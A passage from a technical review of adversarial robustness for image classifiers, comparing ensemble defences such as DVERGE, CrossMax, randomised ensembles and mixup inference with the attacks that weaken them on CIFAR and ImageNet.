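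| Adversarial only | 3 | 77.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial + DVERGE | 3 | 81.4% | 71.4% | 59.1% | 44.1% |
| Adversarial only | 8 | 79.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial + DVERGE | 8 | 85.0% | 72.3% | 57.8% | 40.8% |

Adding DVERGE raises accuracy on clean images and under the smallest attack. At the usual perturbation size, it lowers accuracy by four points in an ensemble of three and by eight points in an ensemble of eight. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capacity, since a network that uses more of its capacity for diverse non-robust features has less left for robust ones. The DVERGE loss is a sum over the other members, so it also carries more weight in a larger ensemble. When they halved its weight in the ensemble of eight, clean accuracy fell and robustness to large perturbations rose.

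*MORA* likewise found that adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles became weaker as they gained members.

So in this setting, adjusting diversity trades clean accuracy against robustness. Adjusting ε in adversarial training does the same, since a smaller ε gives higher clean accuracy but less protection against large perturbations. Yang and colleagues trained the plain version only at 8/255, so their tables do not show whether DVERGE gives a better trade-off than a smaller ε would. The two versions also trained on different attacks, the plain one on attacks against the whole ensemble and the combined one on attacks against each member, because each worked best that way.

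Going from three adversarially trained members to eight multiplies the computation by 2.7 and, in the table, adds 0.7 points at ε = 0.03. Adversarial training is known to benefit from larger networks, so the natural comparison for eight small networks is a single network of the same total size, which Yang and colleagues' tables do not include.

Later work mostly changes which adversarial examples the members train on. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) treats fooling each member as a separate goal and generates training examples that challenge every member as well as the whole ensemble. It tested this on CIFAR-10 with three MobileNets (small networks designed for phones) and with an ensemble of three different designs. Its ensembles had the best accuracy under PGD among the training methods it compared, and fewer attacks fooled all three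 members at once than after ordinary PGD training. The method is the defender's counterpart to *MORA*. If a plain average wastes effort on members already fooled, it also produces weaker examples to train on.

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* proposes interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), which further trains an existing ensemble defence. iGAT generates adversarial examples that are hard for the ensemble as a whole and divides them among the members by a probabilistic rule, so that no member has to learn them all. A second loss term targets each member's worst failures. Across several defences and attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the paper reports improvements of up to 17% over the same ensemble before iGAT.

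*Learning from Peers* (2025) introduced collaborative ensemble adversarial training, in which the members depend on one another during adversarial training instead of training separately. The method drops the data augmentation that makes many ensemble methods slow and uses a simple regulariser based on distance. In the paper's tests, it was the most robust of the ensemble methods under black-box attacks and only slightly slower to train than FASTEN, a method designed for speed. As with iGAT, these tests compare ensembles only with each other, so they cannot show whether one large network would have made better use of the same computing power.

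*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) introduces MRBoost, a method based on boosting, in which each new ensemble member concentrates on the cases that the existing members handle worst. In MRBoost, a case consists of an image, a perturbation and a wrong class, and its margin is the score of the true class minus the score of the wrong one. The method aims to find the mixture of members whose smallest margin over all cases is as large as possible.

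A mixture can classify every attacked image correctly even when each member gets some wrong. Suppose one network has margins of 0.6 and −0.2 on two attacked images, and another has −0.2 and 0.6. Each gets one image wrong, but their average has a margin of 0.2 on both. The attacker will look for new perturbations against the average, so the method has to keep searching for the cases with the smallest margins as the ensemble grows.

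*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* reports that its ensembles beat both earlier boosting methods and larger single models trained end to end. This is the most favourable evidence for ensembles in this line of work, because it answers the objection that the extra members merely add capacity. It is also slightly puzzling, since an ensemble that averages its members is itself one large network with no connections between its parts, and a single network with a few more connections could in principle compute the same thing. The advantage must then come from how boosting trains the parts, and the paper leaves the reason open.

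Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues rate MRBoost less highly, remarking that it did not do better than DVERGE or TRS. That would be surprising for white-box attacks at the usual budget, where even an ensemble of eight DVERGE models without adversarial training kept only 10.7% accuracy under PGD, while an ensemble of three models with plain adversarial training kept 48.2%.

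## Can a different way of combining votes protect an ensemble?

DVERGE, TRS and the other training methods change an ensemble's members and usually combine them by averaging. The combining rule also determines how many members an attacker has to fool, and how badly. Two lines of work replace the average, one with a statistic related to the median and the other with a single member drawn at random for each image.

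### How one member can swing an average

Suppose three members classify an attacked image that belongs to class 1. Two still classify it correctly, with logits of (5, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) for the three classes. The attack causes the third to predict class 2, with logits of (0, 30, 1).

| Rule | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the logits | 3.0 | 11.0 | 0.3 | Class 2 |
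| Average the probabilities | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.01 | Class 1 |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | none | Class 1 |
| Median of the logits | 4 | 2 | 0 | Class 1 |
| Draw one member at random | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 | never | Class 1, two times in three |

Logits have no upper limit, so an attacker facing the first rule can concentrate on one member. The third member's logit for class 2 doesn't need to reach 30, since anything above 6 would win. Averaging probabilities caps each member's influence at one third, while a vote or a median ignores how extreme the outlier is. Under any of these three rules, the attacker has to shift a second member's output as well.

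### CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a rule called CrossMax. They took the idea from Vickrey auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid cannot set the price. The rule has three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. From each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
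3. Take the median score for each class, and answer with the class whose median is highest.

| | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | (5, 1, 0) | (0, −4, −5) | (0, −4, −1) |
| Member 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (0, −2, −4) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Member 3 (fooled) | (0, 30, 1) | (−30, 0, −29) | (−30, 0, −25) |
| Median | | | (0, −2, −1) |

CrossMax correctly predicts class 1, whereas averaging the logits gave class 2. A plain median also gets this image right, so the example does not show what the two subtractions are for. The second subtraction also has the strange side effect of lifting class 3, which no member predicts, above class 2.

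The case for the subtractions is mostly empirical. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked the ensemble at ε = 4/255. The ensemble kept 4% accuracy with neither subtraction, 4% with only the first, 0% with only the second, and 22% with both in the order above. Reversing the order gave 0%. All five tests used the same ten fragile networks, so the two subtractions either made the networks' joint weaknesses much rarer or made them harder for a gradient attack to find.

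### The multi-resolution self-ensemble

The full defence adds two more ideas. The first is to show the network several versions of each image at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan make copies of a CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, add noise, scale every copy back to full size and add noise again. They also shift the copies by up to three pixels and vary their contrast and colour at random. The four copies go into the network as one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. The inspiration was the tiny involuntary movements of the human eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of an object.

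The second idea is to build an ensemble from the layers of a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer of a ResNet-152, a large image network, then attacked the network's final prediction at ε = 8/255. Only the classifiers on the last few layers predicted the attacker's chosen class, while the earlier ones mostly still predicted the original class. Attacks aimed at the early, middle or late layers also mainly affected predictions from the targeted third of the network. They used CrossMax to combine the layers' predictions into a "self-ensemble", taking the third-highest score for each class instead of the median because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

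These are transfer results, like the low transfer rates between DVERGE members, so they don't bound the success rate of an attack that targets every layer at once.

The accuracies that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported were nonetheless remarkable. They used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, at ε = 8/255, and no adversarial training:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
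| Multi-resolution network alone | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Self-ensemble of its layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three self-ensembles combined by CrossMax | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Best leaderboard entry at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

Light adversarial training with single-step attacks raised the figures in the third row to 78.1% and 51.3%, well above both records. The 71.9% comes from 128 test images, so sampling error alone could shift it by about eight points either way. The headline CIFAR-100 figure, 48.2%, is higher than the accuracy the same table lists after either of the two attacks in the suite, 40.6% after the first and 37.3% after the second. The higher figure seems to come from running the attacked images through the network once more, with fresh random noise that leads it to classify some of them correctly.

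Fort and Lakshminarayanan's second kind of evidence was how attacks on their model looked. Attacks on ordinary networks look like noise, but large changes made by following their model's gradients looked meaningful. One attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and another gave a cloud the outline of a snowy mountain. Starting from a plain grey image, the gradients produced recognisable pictures of the target class. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust. The pictures also seemed to rule out gradient masking, since useless gradients could hardly have produced them.

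### Attacking the averaged version

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and attacked it at ε = 8/255. (Their first version overstated the damage because of a bug, and the figures here are the corrected ones.) They strengthened the attack in stages, testing on 100 images and averaging over ten runs:

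| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, built on a version that averages | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, building adversarial examples on that version, and then testing them on the real defence. This probably works better than most attacks built on a different model because the two models share every weight and differ only in the last few operations.

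The direct attack goes wrong in the three-member example. A gradient attack will try to raise the score of class 3, the runner-up. That score is −1, which is member 1's −5 minus member 2's −4, so raising it means making member 1 favour class 3 more and member 2 favour it less. The attacker can't gain by lowering class 1's score either, because it is 0 by construction and stays at 0 under any small change. Some small changes to the image also switch which member supplies the median, which makes the gradient jump.

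An average has none of these problems. Its gradient pushes all the members towards the wrong class together, and once most of them give that class a high score, CrossMax picks it too. CrossMax protects the ensemble against a single member with extreme scores, but this attack works by shifting most of the members.

The defence's random choices also hid the slope of the loss. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, the surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, and averaging over many random draws revealed a clear overall slope. Their final attack used up to 100 draws per step, and using more brought no consistent gain.

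This also explains why the gradients looked meaningful. The pictures came from large changes, up to half the colour range, and at that scale the surface has a usable slope even if it is jagged close to the image. Zhang and colleagues add that robust models often have readable gradients, but readable gradients do not imply that a model is robust. They cite an earlier defence, ME-Net, which also produced readable perturbations but had low robustness under adaptive attack.

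They tested a single self-ensemble, not the combination of three that scored 72%. The models and training code for that combination were not public. It probably would not do much better, because it adds another round of CrossMax to the rule that hid the gradients.

Zhang and colleagues still consider the multi-resolution idea useful for interpreting and visualising models, and for generating and editing images with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used it to make adversarial images that fooled commercial systems such as GPT-4. As a defence, its 11% accuracy under attack at the usual budget is better than the zero of an ordinary network, but far below what adversarial training achieves.

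### Drawing one member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each image and returns that member's answer, so it takes no more compute to run than a single model. The attacker may know every member and its chance of selection, but cannot know which one will answer. Success is usually measured by expected accuracy, which is the accuracy averaged over the random choice of member. For example, if a perturbation fools only members with a combined 30% chance of selection, expected accuracy on that image is 70%.

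In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) use game theory to argue for randomised defences. One player chooses a classifier and the other chooses how to alter the images. In a pure Nash equilibrium, the classifier and the attack are both fixed, and neither player gains by switching. They prove that no such equilibrium exists for two-class problems if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering images. When the defender adapts to the current attack, a different attack becomes the best one.

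They also prove that a random mixture can beat any fixed classifier in this game. The mixture uses the original classifier most of the time and occasionally uses a second one, chosen as the best response to the strongest attack on the first. In their toy example, an attacker can fool an undefended classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but opens up four new ones, leaving 7. A 50:50 mixture halves the success of six old attacks and adds three new ones that work half the time, so the attacker succeeds on an average of 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 points.

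*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) completed the picture by showing that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides may randomise.

Pinot and colleagues based a method, boosted adversarial training (BAT), on the theorem. The first network is adversarially trained. The second is trained with standard training on adversarial examples made against the first. With the second chosen at random 20% of the time, the pair had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD at ε = 0.031, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%.

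### A loss that points between the members

Pinot and colleagues tried to attack their own defence properly by running PGD on the expected loss. Their ensemble had only two members, so they could compute this loss exactly instead of estimating it by EOT. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the expected loss is the wrong objective for the attack.

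An example is an ensemble of two linear members, each drawn half the time. Each member has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, and the two gradients are orthogonal. The attacker has an L2 budget of 1.2.

| Perturbation | Margins | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 0.31 | 100% |
| All 1.2 against member 1 | −0.2 and 1 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Split evenly between both | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.62 | 100% |

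The even split has the highest loss but fools none of the members. PGD on the expected loss moves directly toward it, because the gradient of an average points between the members' gradients. A better search for the maximum does not help the attack and may even weaken it. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave PGD ten random restarts against a BAT ensemble, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0%.

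Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most likely to be drawn. For each, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and pushes the image just far enough in that direction to cross it. It keeps the change only if expected accuracy does not go up. For linear members on two-class problems, they prove that if all members classify an image correctly and some perturbation within the budget can fool at least one of them, ARC finds such a perturbation. For neural networks, it repeats the procedure in small steps, treating each network as linear around the current image.

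Against a BAT ensemble of two ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, ARC lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%. The first member alone had 45.7%, so adding the second reduced accuracy under attack. The same happened on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and with all five network designs tested, where the ensembles scored three to six percentage points below the single network. Under ARC, a BAT ensemble was most accurate when the first member was always drawn.

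They also tested random selection among three DVERGE networks. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks made on the others, so the three should have been close to ideal for this defence. If no perturbation fooled more than one of them, expected accuracy would be at least 67%. PGD on the expected loss reduced it to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%, so ARC's perturbations fooled about two and a half of the three networks on average.

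### When random choice helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, followed the attack with a theory of when such ensembles can work at all. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each of two members. Let q be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but not both with the same perturbation. Drawing each half the time then gives an error rate under attack of

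$$\frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q}{2}$$

This beats the better member only if q is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. Otherwise, it is best to use the better member every time. An uneven mixture of two members is never the only best choice, which already counts against BAT's 80:20 split.

BAT fails the condition because its second member is defenceless, so η₂ = 1. In fact this alone shows that the 55% was too high, without any new attack. On the 42% of images where the first member is robust, the attacker can still fool the second, which leaves 80% expected accuracy. On the other 58%, the attacker can at least fool the first, which leaves 20% or less. The total is at most

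$$0.42 \times 0.8 + 0.58 \times 0.2 = 0.452$$

So members should be about equally robust. Drawing a member at random then has one advantage over averaging logits, in that it can never do worse than the worst member. Suppose an attacker can fool one of two members on 30% of images and the other on a different 30%, and each is very overconfident when fooled. The average is wrong on 60% of images, but a random draw is wrong on only 30%.

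Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method, BARRE, around these conditions. It starts from an adversarially trained network. Each new member begins as a copy of the last and trains on attacks against the whole randomised ensemble, itself included. Their results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, under ARC at ε = 8/255, were:

| Model | Networks run per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
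| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 81.0% | 48.7% |
| Four trained separately, one drawn | 1 | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| Four trained with BARRE, one drawn | 1 | 83.5% | 52.1% |
| Four trained with MRBoost, all averaged | 4 | 85.1% | 52.2% |

Random choice improves the result here by 3.4 points. But 2.7 of those points can be gained by choosing among four adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random starting weights, with no effort to make them diverse. The defender also has to train and store all four networks, so random choice only reduces the computation needed to run them.

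In the same paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag dispute the claim that MRBoost's ensembles beat larger single networks. They found that a larger adversarially trained network could match MRBoost's robustness with the same computation per image.

### Whether the randomness itself matters

For two-class problems, the defender never needs to choose a member at random. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that for any randomised ensemble, some fixed weighted vote of the same members does at least as well under attack. The fixed vote answers "class 1" whenever the combined weight of the members voting for it exceeds a set threshold. Picking the threshold at random for each image would give the same expected error under attack as the randomised ensemble. That expected error is an average over thresholds, so the best single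 threshold does at least as well.

This no longer holds with more classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, including Pinot, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely images, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. Neighbouring images are so close that an attacker can turn either one into the same altered image. A fixed classifier must give that altered image one label, so it cannot be right for both neighbours, and under attack it classifies at most two of the five images correctly. A random classifier can give each of the two labels half the time, which raises accuracy from 40% to 50%. The paper also constructs cases where the gap approaches 50 percentage points.

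These examples need images of different classes within 2ε of each other. At the usual budget, that means no colour value differs by more than 16 levels out of 255, and photographs of different objects are seldom that similar. The theorem for two classes is therefore probably the better guide for practical image classifiers, although it compares the draw with the best possible fixed vote, which may not be the vote the defender uses.

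*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) has a related result for classifiers that add random noise to their input. One can draw the noise in advance, keep the same draws for every image and take a majority vote over the resulting predictions. With enough draws, this fixed classifier very likely performs about as well under attack as the random one.

A fixed classifier also gives an attacker no benefit from submitting the same image repeatedly. If the ensemble instead picks a member at random for each query, repeated attempts can succeed even when expected accuracy is high. A perturbation that fools one of five equally likely members leaves expected accuracy at 80%, but ten attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

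Attacks on randomised ensembles are also still improving. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) argues that earlier attacks each lack at least one of two properties a good attack should have, and proposes a new one with guarantees for linear members on two-class problems. A version appeared in 2025 as Heredia's *Lattice Climber Attack*. BARRE's lead of a few points was measured with ARC, which is not guaranteed to find the most damaging perturbation, so a stronger attack could reduce that lead.

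Researchers do not always test new randomised defences against attacks of this kind. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train each member on a different subset of the input features and let a random selection of members answer each query. On synthetic two-class data, they measure how many queries an attacker who sees only the predicted labels needs to fool the ensemble. A higher count means more work for that attacker, but it is weak evidence of robustness against one who has the members' weights and can average over the random selection without querying the ensemble.

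## How does mixup inference work?

Mixup inference (MI) blends the input with other images, classifies each blend with a single network and averages the results, whereas a randomised ensemble varies the network. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2020) designed MI in *Mixup Inference* for networks trained with mixup, a technique that trains on blended images.

### Training on blended images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the technique mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary data. Each training example combines two random images, x_i and x_j, and their labels y_i and y_j, written as lists of class probabilities:

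$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck looks like a double exposure, and the network is trained to output 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck. The weight λ is drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1 for the CIFAR networks. Mixup takes a few lines of code and barely slows training. It lowered a ResNet-18's error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. The idea became popular, and *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 70 methods that combine training examples.

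As λ goes from 0 to 1, the target moves in a straight line from one label to the other, so training encourages the network's output to do the same. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues checked this at points between training images. At these points, their mixup network was less likely than one trained without mixup to predict a class that belonged to neither image, and its gradients were smaller.

Smaller gradients should make a network harder to attack, and against a single-step attack they do. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, measured the accuracy of large CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 (the last row is their own method, which combines mixup with adversarial training):

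| Training | Clean | FGSM (one step) | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 43.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Mixup | 96.8% | 67.4% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.7% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 45.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial | 93.6% | 66.2% | 50.1% | 45.1% |

Mixup is nine percentage points more accurate than adversarial training under FGSM, but the mixup network classifies fewer than 1% of images correctly after 20 steps of PGD. The mixup network that Pang and colleagues used did little better, with 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 200 steps.

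Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had already seen the same pattern on ImageNet. Compared with an ordinary network, mixup reduced the error under a single-step attack from 90.7% to 75.2%, but under a ten-step attack only from 99.9% to 99.6%. *Region Mixup* (2024), which proposes a later variant, reports white-box tests only with FGSM. It omits iterative PGD on the grounds that the attack is strong enough to reduce the practical relevance of any gain, but that strength is a reason to include it.

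*Manifold Mixup* (2018), which blends the network's internal features as well as its inputs, offers the explanation that interpolation trains the network only along the directions between examples, while an attacker can move in any direction. Networks trained with this method were more robust to FGSM but not significantly more robust to PGD. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a network from scratch for their multi-resolution defence, mixup made it more robust only if the network also received each image at several resolutions.

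### Why mixup helps against weak attacks

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, prove a result that explains the gain against small attacks. They first rewrite mixup without blended labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so training on a blend with the target "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck" is the same, on average, as labelling that blend "cat" 70% of the time and "truck" 30%. Mixup therefore amounts to keeping each image's own label and moving the image part of the way towards another. When λ is uniform, the average move is a third of the way.

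They then approximate the loss on the moved image from the slope and curvature of the network's output at the original image. This gives the ordinary loss plus terms that penalise slope and curvature. For a two-class network built from ReLUs, the curvature of the output is zero almost everywhere. The approximate mixup loss is then at least as large as the average, over the training images, of

$$\ell_i \;+\; r_i\,|p_i - y_i|\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; \frac{r_i^2}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2$$

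Here ℓ_i is the ordinary loss on image i, f is the network's single logit, p_i is the probability the network gives to class 1, and y_i is the label, 1 or 0. The expression approximates the loss after the most damaging change to the image of L2 size r_i, so training that lowers the mixup loss also limits the damage from an attack of that size.

How much this protects depends on r_i:

$$r_i = \big|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),\, x_i)\big| \cdot \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda] \cdot c$$

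where c is a lower limit on the length of the training images (as vectors of pixel values) and 𝔼[1 − λ] is the average move, one third in the uniform case. The cosine is there because of where the images move. If the pixel values are centred so that the average image is zero, a move towards a random image is on average a move towards zero, straight back along the image itself. The first penalty therefore applies to the slope in that one direction, and the cosine says how much of the gradient lies along it.

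A rough calculation suggests that r_i is small for photographs. Suppose the centred pixel values have a typical size of 0.25. A CIFAR image then has a length of about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9, and r_i is about 4.6 times the cosine. A budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, and r_i would reach that only if the cosine were about 0.38. If the gradient pointed in a random direction relative to the image, the cosine would typically be about 0.018 and r_i about 0.08. Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured the cosines on a toy problem with 100 random points in ten dimensions. The smallest rose from almost zero to 0.06 during training, and several exceeded 0.8, but large cosines are much more likely in ten dimensions than in 3,072.

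The theorem also bounds an approximation rather than the true loss under attack, and it assumes that the network already classifies the training images correctly. The approximation was close to the real mixup loss in tests of small models on a two-dimensional toy data set. The paper uses the result to explain robustness to small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and suggests combining mixup with adversarial training against stronger ones.

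### Interpolated adversarial training

Lamb and colleagues had already tried that combination. For each update, interpolated adversarial training:

1. computes the mixup loss on a batch of clean images;
2. runs seven steps of PGD to turn each image into an adversarial example;
3. computes the mixup loss on these, blending adversarial examples with one another;
4. averages the two losses and adjusts the weights.

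In the table above, this raised clean accuracy by almost six points over plain adversarial training, with the same accuracy under 20-step PGD. Plain adversarial training also used clean and adversarial images in equal parts, so the comparison is fair in that respect. One explanation Lamb and colleagues give is that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and blending creates new examples.

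The robustness appears to be real. On a smaller network at ε = 5/255, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only half a point, and transfer attacks did less damage than white-box ones. But the interpolated version isn't always as robust as plain adversarial training. On the same network, it was three points more accurate at ε = 2/255 but four points less accurate at 10/255. With a larger network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was five points less accurate than plain adversarial training under 20-step PGD at the usual budget.

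### Blending the test image

A network trained with mixup normally receives unblended images at test time. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) argues that, because mixup in effect trains the network on transformed images, one should ideally transform each test image in the same way and then map the output back. Pang and colleagues altered the test image for a different reason, to disrupt an attack already present in it.

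MI classifies an input x, clean or attacked, as follows:

1. Draw another image s at random from a fixed pool.
2. Blend the two into λx + (1 − λ)s.
3. Run the network F on the blend.
4. Repeat with K different images, average the outputs, and answer with the class that has the highest average.

$$F_{\mathrm{MI}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)s_k\big)$$

λ is random in training but fixed at inference. The code that Pang and colleagues released uses 0.5 for networks trained with mixup alone and 0.6 for interpolated adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues give K as 5 or 15, depending on the variant, so classifying an image with the defence takes about 5 or 15 times as much computation.

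Pang and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is perturbation shrinkage. If x is a clean image x₀ plus a perturbation δ, the blend is

$$\lambda x_0 + \lambda\delta + (1-\lambda)s$$

With λ = 0.6, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255. The second mechanism, input transfer, relies on the attacker having computed δ for x₀. Mixing in another image moves the input far from x₀, where δ may have much less effect.

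### Which images to blend in

The variants of MI differ in where the other images come from. MI-OL ("other label") draws them from every class except the one the network predicts for the unblended input. Suppose the network is perfectly linear between examples and assigns probability 1 to the correct class of every clean image. With ten classes and λ = 0.6, the output for a clean cat image is then 0.6 for "cat" and about 0.044 on average for each of the other nine classes, so the prediction is still "cat" by a wide margin.

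MI-PL ("predicted label") mixes the input only with images from the class the model predicted. A clean image of a cat is mixed with other cats, so "cat" keeps its full probability of 1. But if an attack has made the model classify the cat as a truck, MI-PL mixes in real trucks, which add 0.4 to the probability of "truck".

MI-PL is therefore poor at recovering the right label, but it can help detect an attack. On a clean image, confidence in the predicted class should stay the same. If it drops, the original prediction probably depended on a perturbation that works less well on the blends. For example, if λ = 0.5 and the perturbation stopped working altogether, confidence in "truck" would be only the 0.5 that comes from the real trucks.

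The third variant, MI-Combined, first runs MI-PL to detect attacks. It applies MI-OL if the image looks attacked and otherwise keeps the network's original prediction, so clean images that pass the check avoid the accuracy loss that MI-OL causes. The released code sets λ to 0.5 for the detection step and 0.4 for MI-OL, with a detection threshold of 0.2.

### Does blending weaken the attack more than the image?

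In their conference slides, Pang and colleagues write that the two mechanisms "obtain higher signal-to-noise ratio". Shrinkage alone can't raise the ratio, because blending multiplies both the clean image and the perturbation by 0.6.

The effect on the answer is easy to work out in the linear case. Let D be the probability of the true class minus that of the wrong class that the network predicts for the attacked image, so that D is negative. MI-OL draws images from the other L − 1 classes. One of these is the true class, which gains (1 − λ)/(L − 1) on average, while the wrong class gains nothing. If the perturbation's effect is proportional to its size, and is the same on the blend as on the original image, then everything the attacked image contributes shrinks by λ, and the new gap is

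$$D_{\mathrm{MI}} = \lambda D + \frac{1-\lambda}{L-1}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the attacked cat image 0.2 for cat and 0.7 for truck, a gap of −0.5. With λ = 0.6 and ten classes, MI changes this gap to −0.3 + 0.044 = −0.256, so the prediction is still "truck". The added 0.044 corrects the prediction only if the wrong class led by less than 0.074 before MI. With a hundred classes, that threshold falls to 0.007.

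MI therefore needs the perturbation's effect to fall by more than λ. Before the attack, the gap between cat and truck was 1 in the ideal case, so the perturbation lowered it by 1.5. On the blend, the clean image contributes 0.6 to the gap and the bonus adds 0.044. The answer is right only if the perturbation now takes away less than 0.644:

| How the perturbation behaves on the blend | Amount it takes away | Gap | Answer |
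|---|---|---|---|
| Effect proportional to size, same on every image | 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 | −0.26 | Truck |
| Effect proportional to size squared | 1.5 × 0.36 = 0.54 | +0.10 | Cat |
| Proportional to size, but half is lost on a new image | 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.45 | +0.19 | Cat |

The second row shows perturbation shrinkage in a form that would work, and the third shows input transfer. Both are plausible. Pang and colleagues start from the view that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave non-linearly close to their inputs, in which case a perturbation's effect need not be proportional to its size. But non-linearity can also make shrinkage less effective. If PGD has pushed the image well past the decision boundary, the probability of the wrong class is already near its maximum, and a perturbation 60% as large may do almost as much harm.

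Input transfer has a different weakness. It works to the extent that δ is specific to x₀, which it is because the attacker didn't know about the blending. An attacker who does know can look for a perturbation that works on many blends at once.

### Tests against an unaware attacker

Most of Pang and colleagues' tests used oblivious attacks. On CIFAR-10, against a 200-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, MI-OL raised the accuracy of a network trained with interpolated adversarial training from 42.5% to 63.3%. It lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 84.2%.

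If the network behaved linearly, MI-OL would not reduce clean accuracy, because the correct class would keep a lead of more than 0.5. But clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points, which shows how far the real network is from linear. Pang and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their formulas and their measurements, which they attribute to mixup encouraging linear behaviour during training without guaranteeing it.

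They also compared MI with simpler ways of altering the input before classifying it, such as adding random noise or rotating the image. Random cropping and resizing, averaged over many random versions of the same input, reached 60.3% on the same network. That is a gain of 17.8 points, compared with 20.8 for MI, without blending in any other image. This suggests that most of MI's gain comes from disturbing a perturbation fitted to one exact input, which many kinds of random change can do. The released code uses 1,000 images to test the noise method. If the other tests were the same size, chance could account for part of MI's three-point lead.

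The ablations indicate that mixup training matters too. Pang and colleagues applied MI-OL to a standard network and an adversarially trained one, neither trained on blended images. Both were less accurate under attack than their mixup-trained counterparts with the same defence. This would be expected if MI needs a network that can handle blended images, regardless of how blending affects the perturbation.

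Tramèr and colleagues argue that such oblivious attacks should serve only as a sanity check, because it isn't hard to defend against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. When they included the mixing step in the attack, MI-OL's accuracy on the interpolated adversarially trained network fell to 43.9%.

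## What happens when the attacker includes the mixing step?

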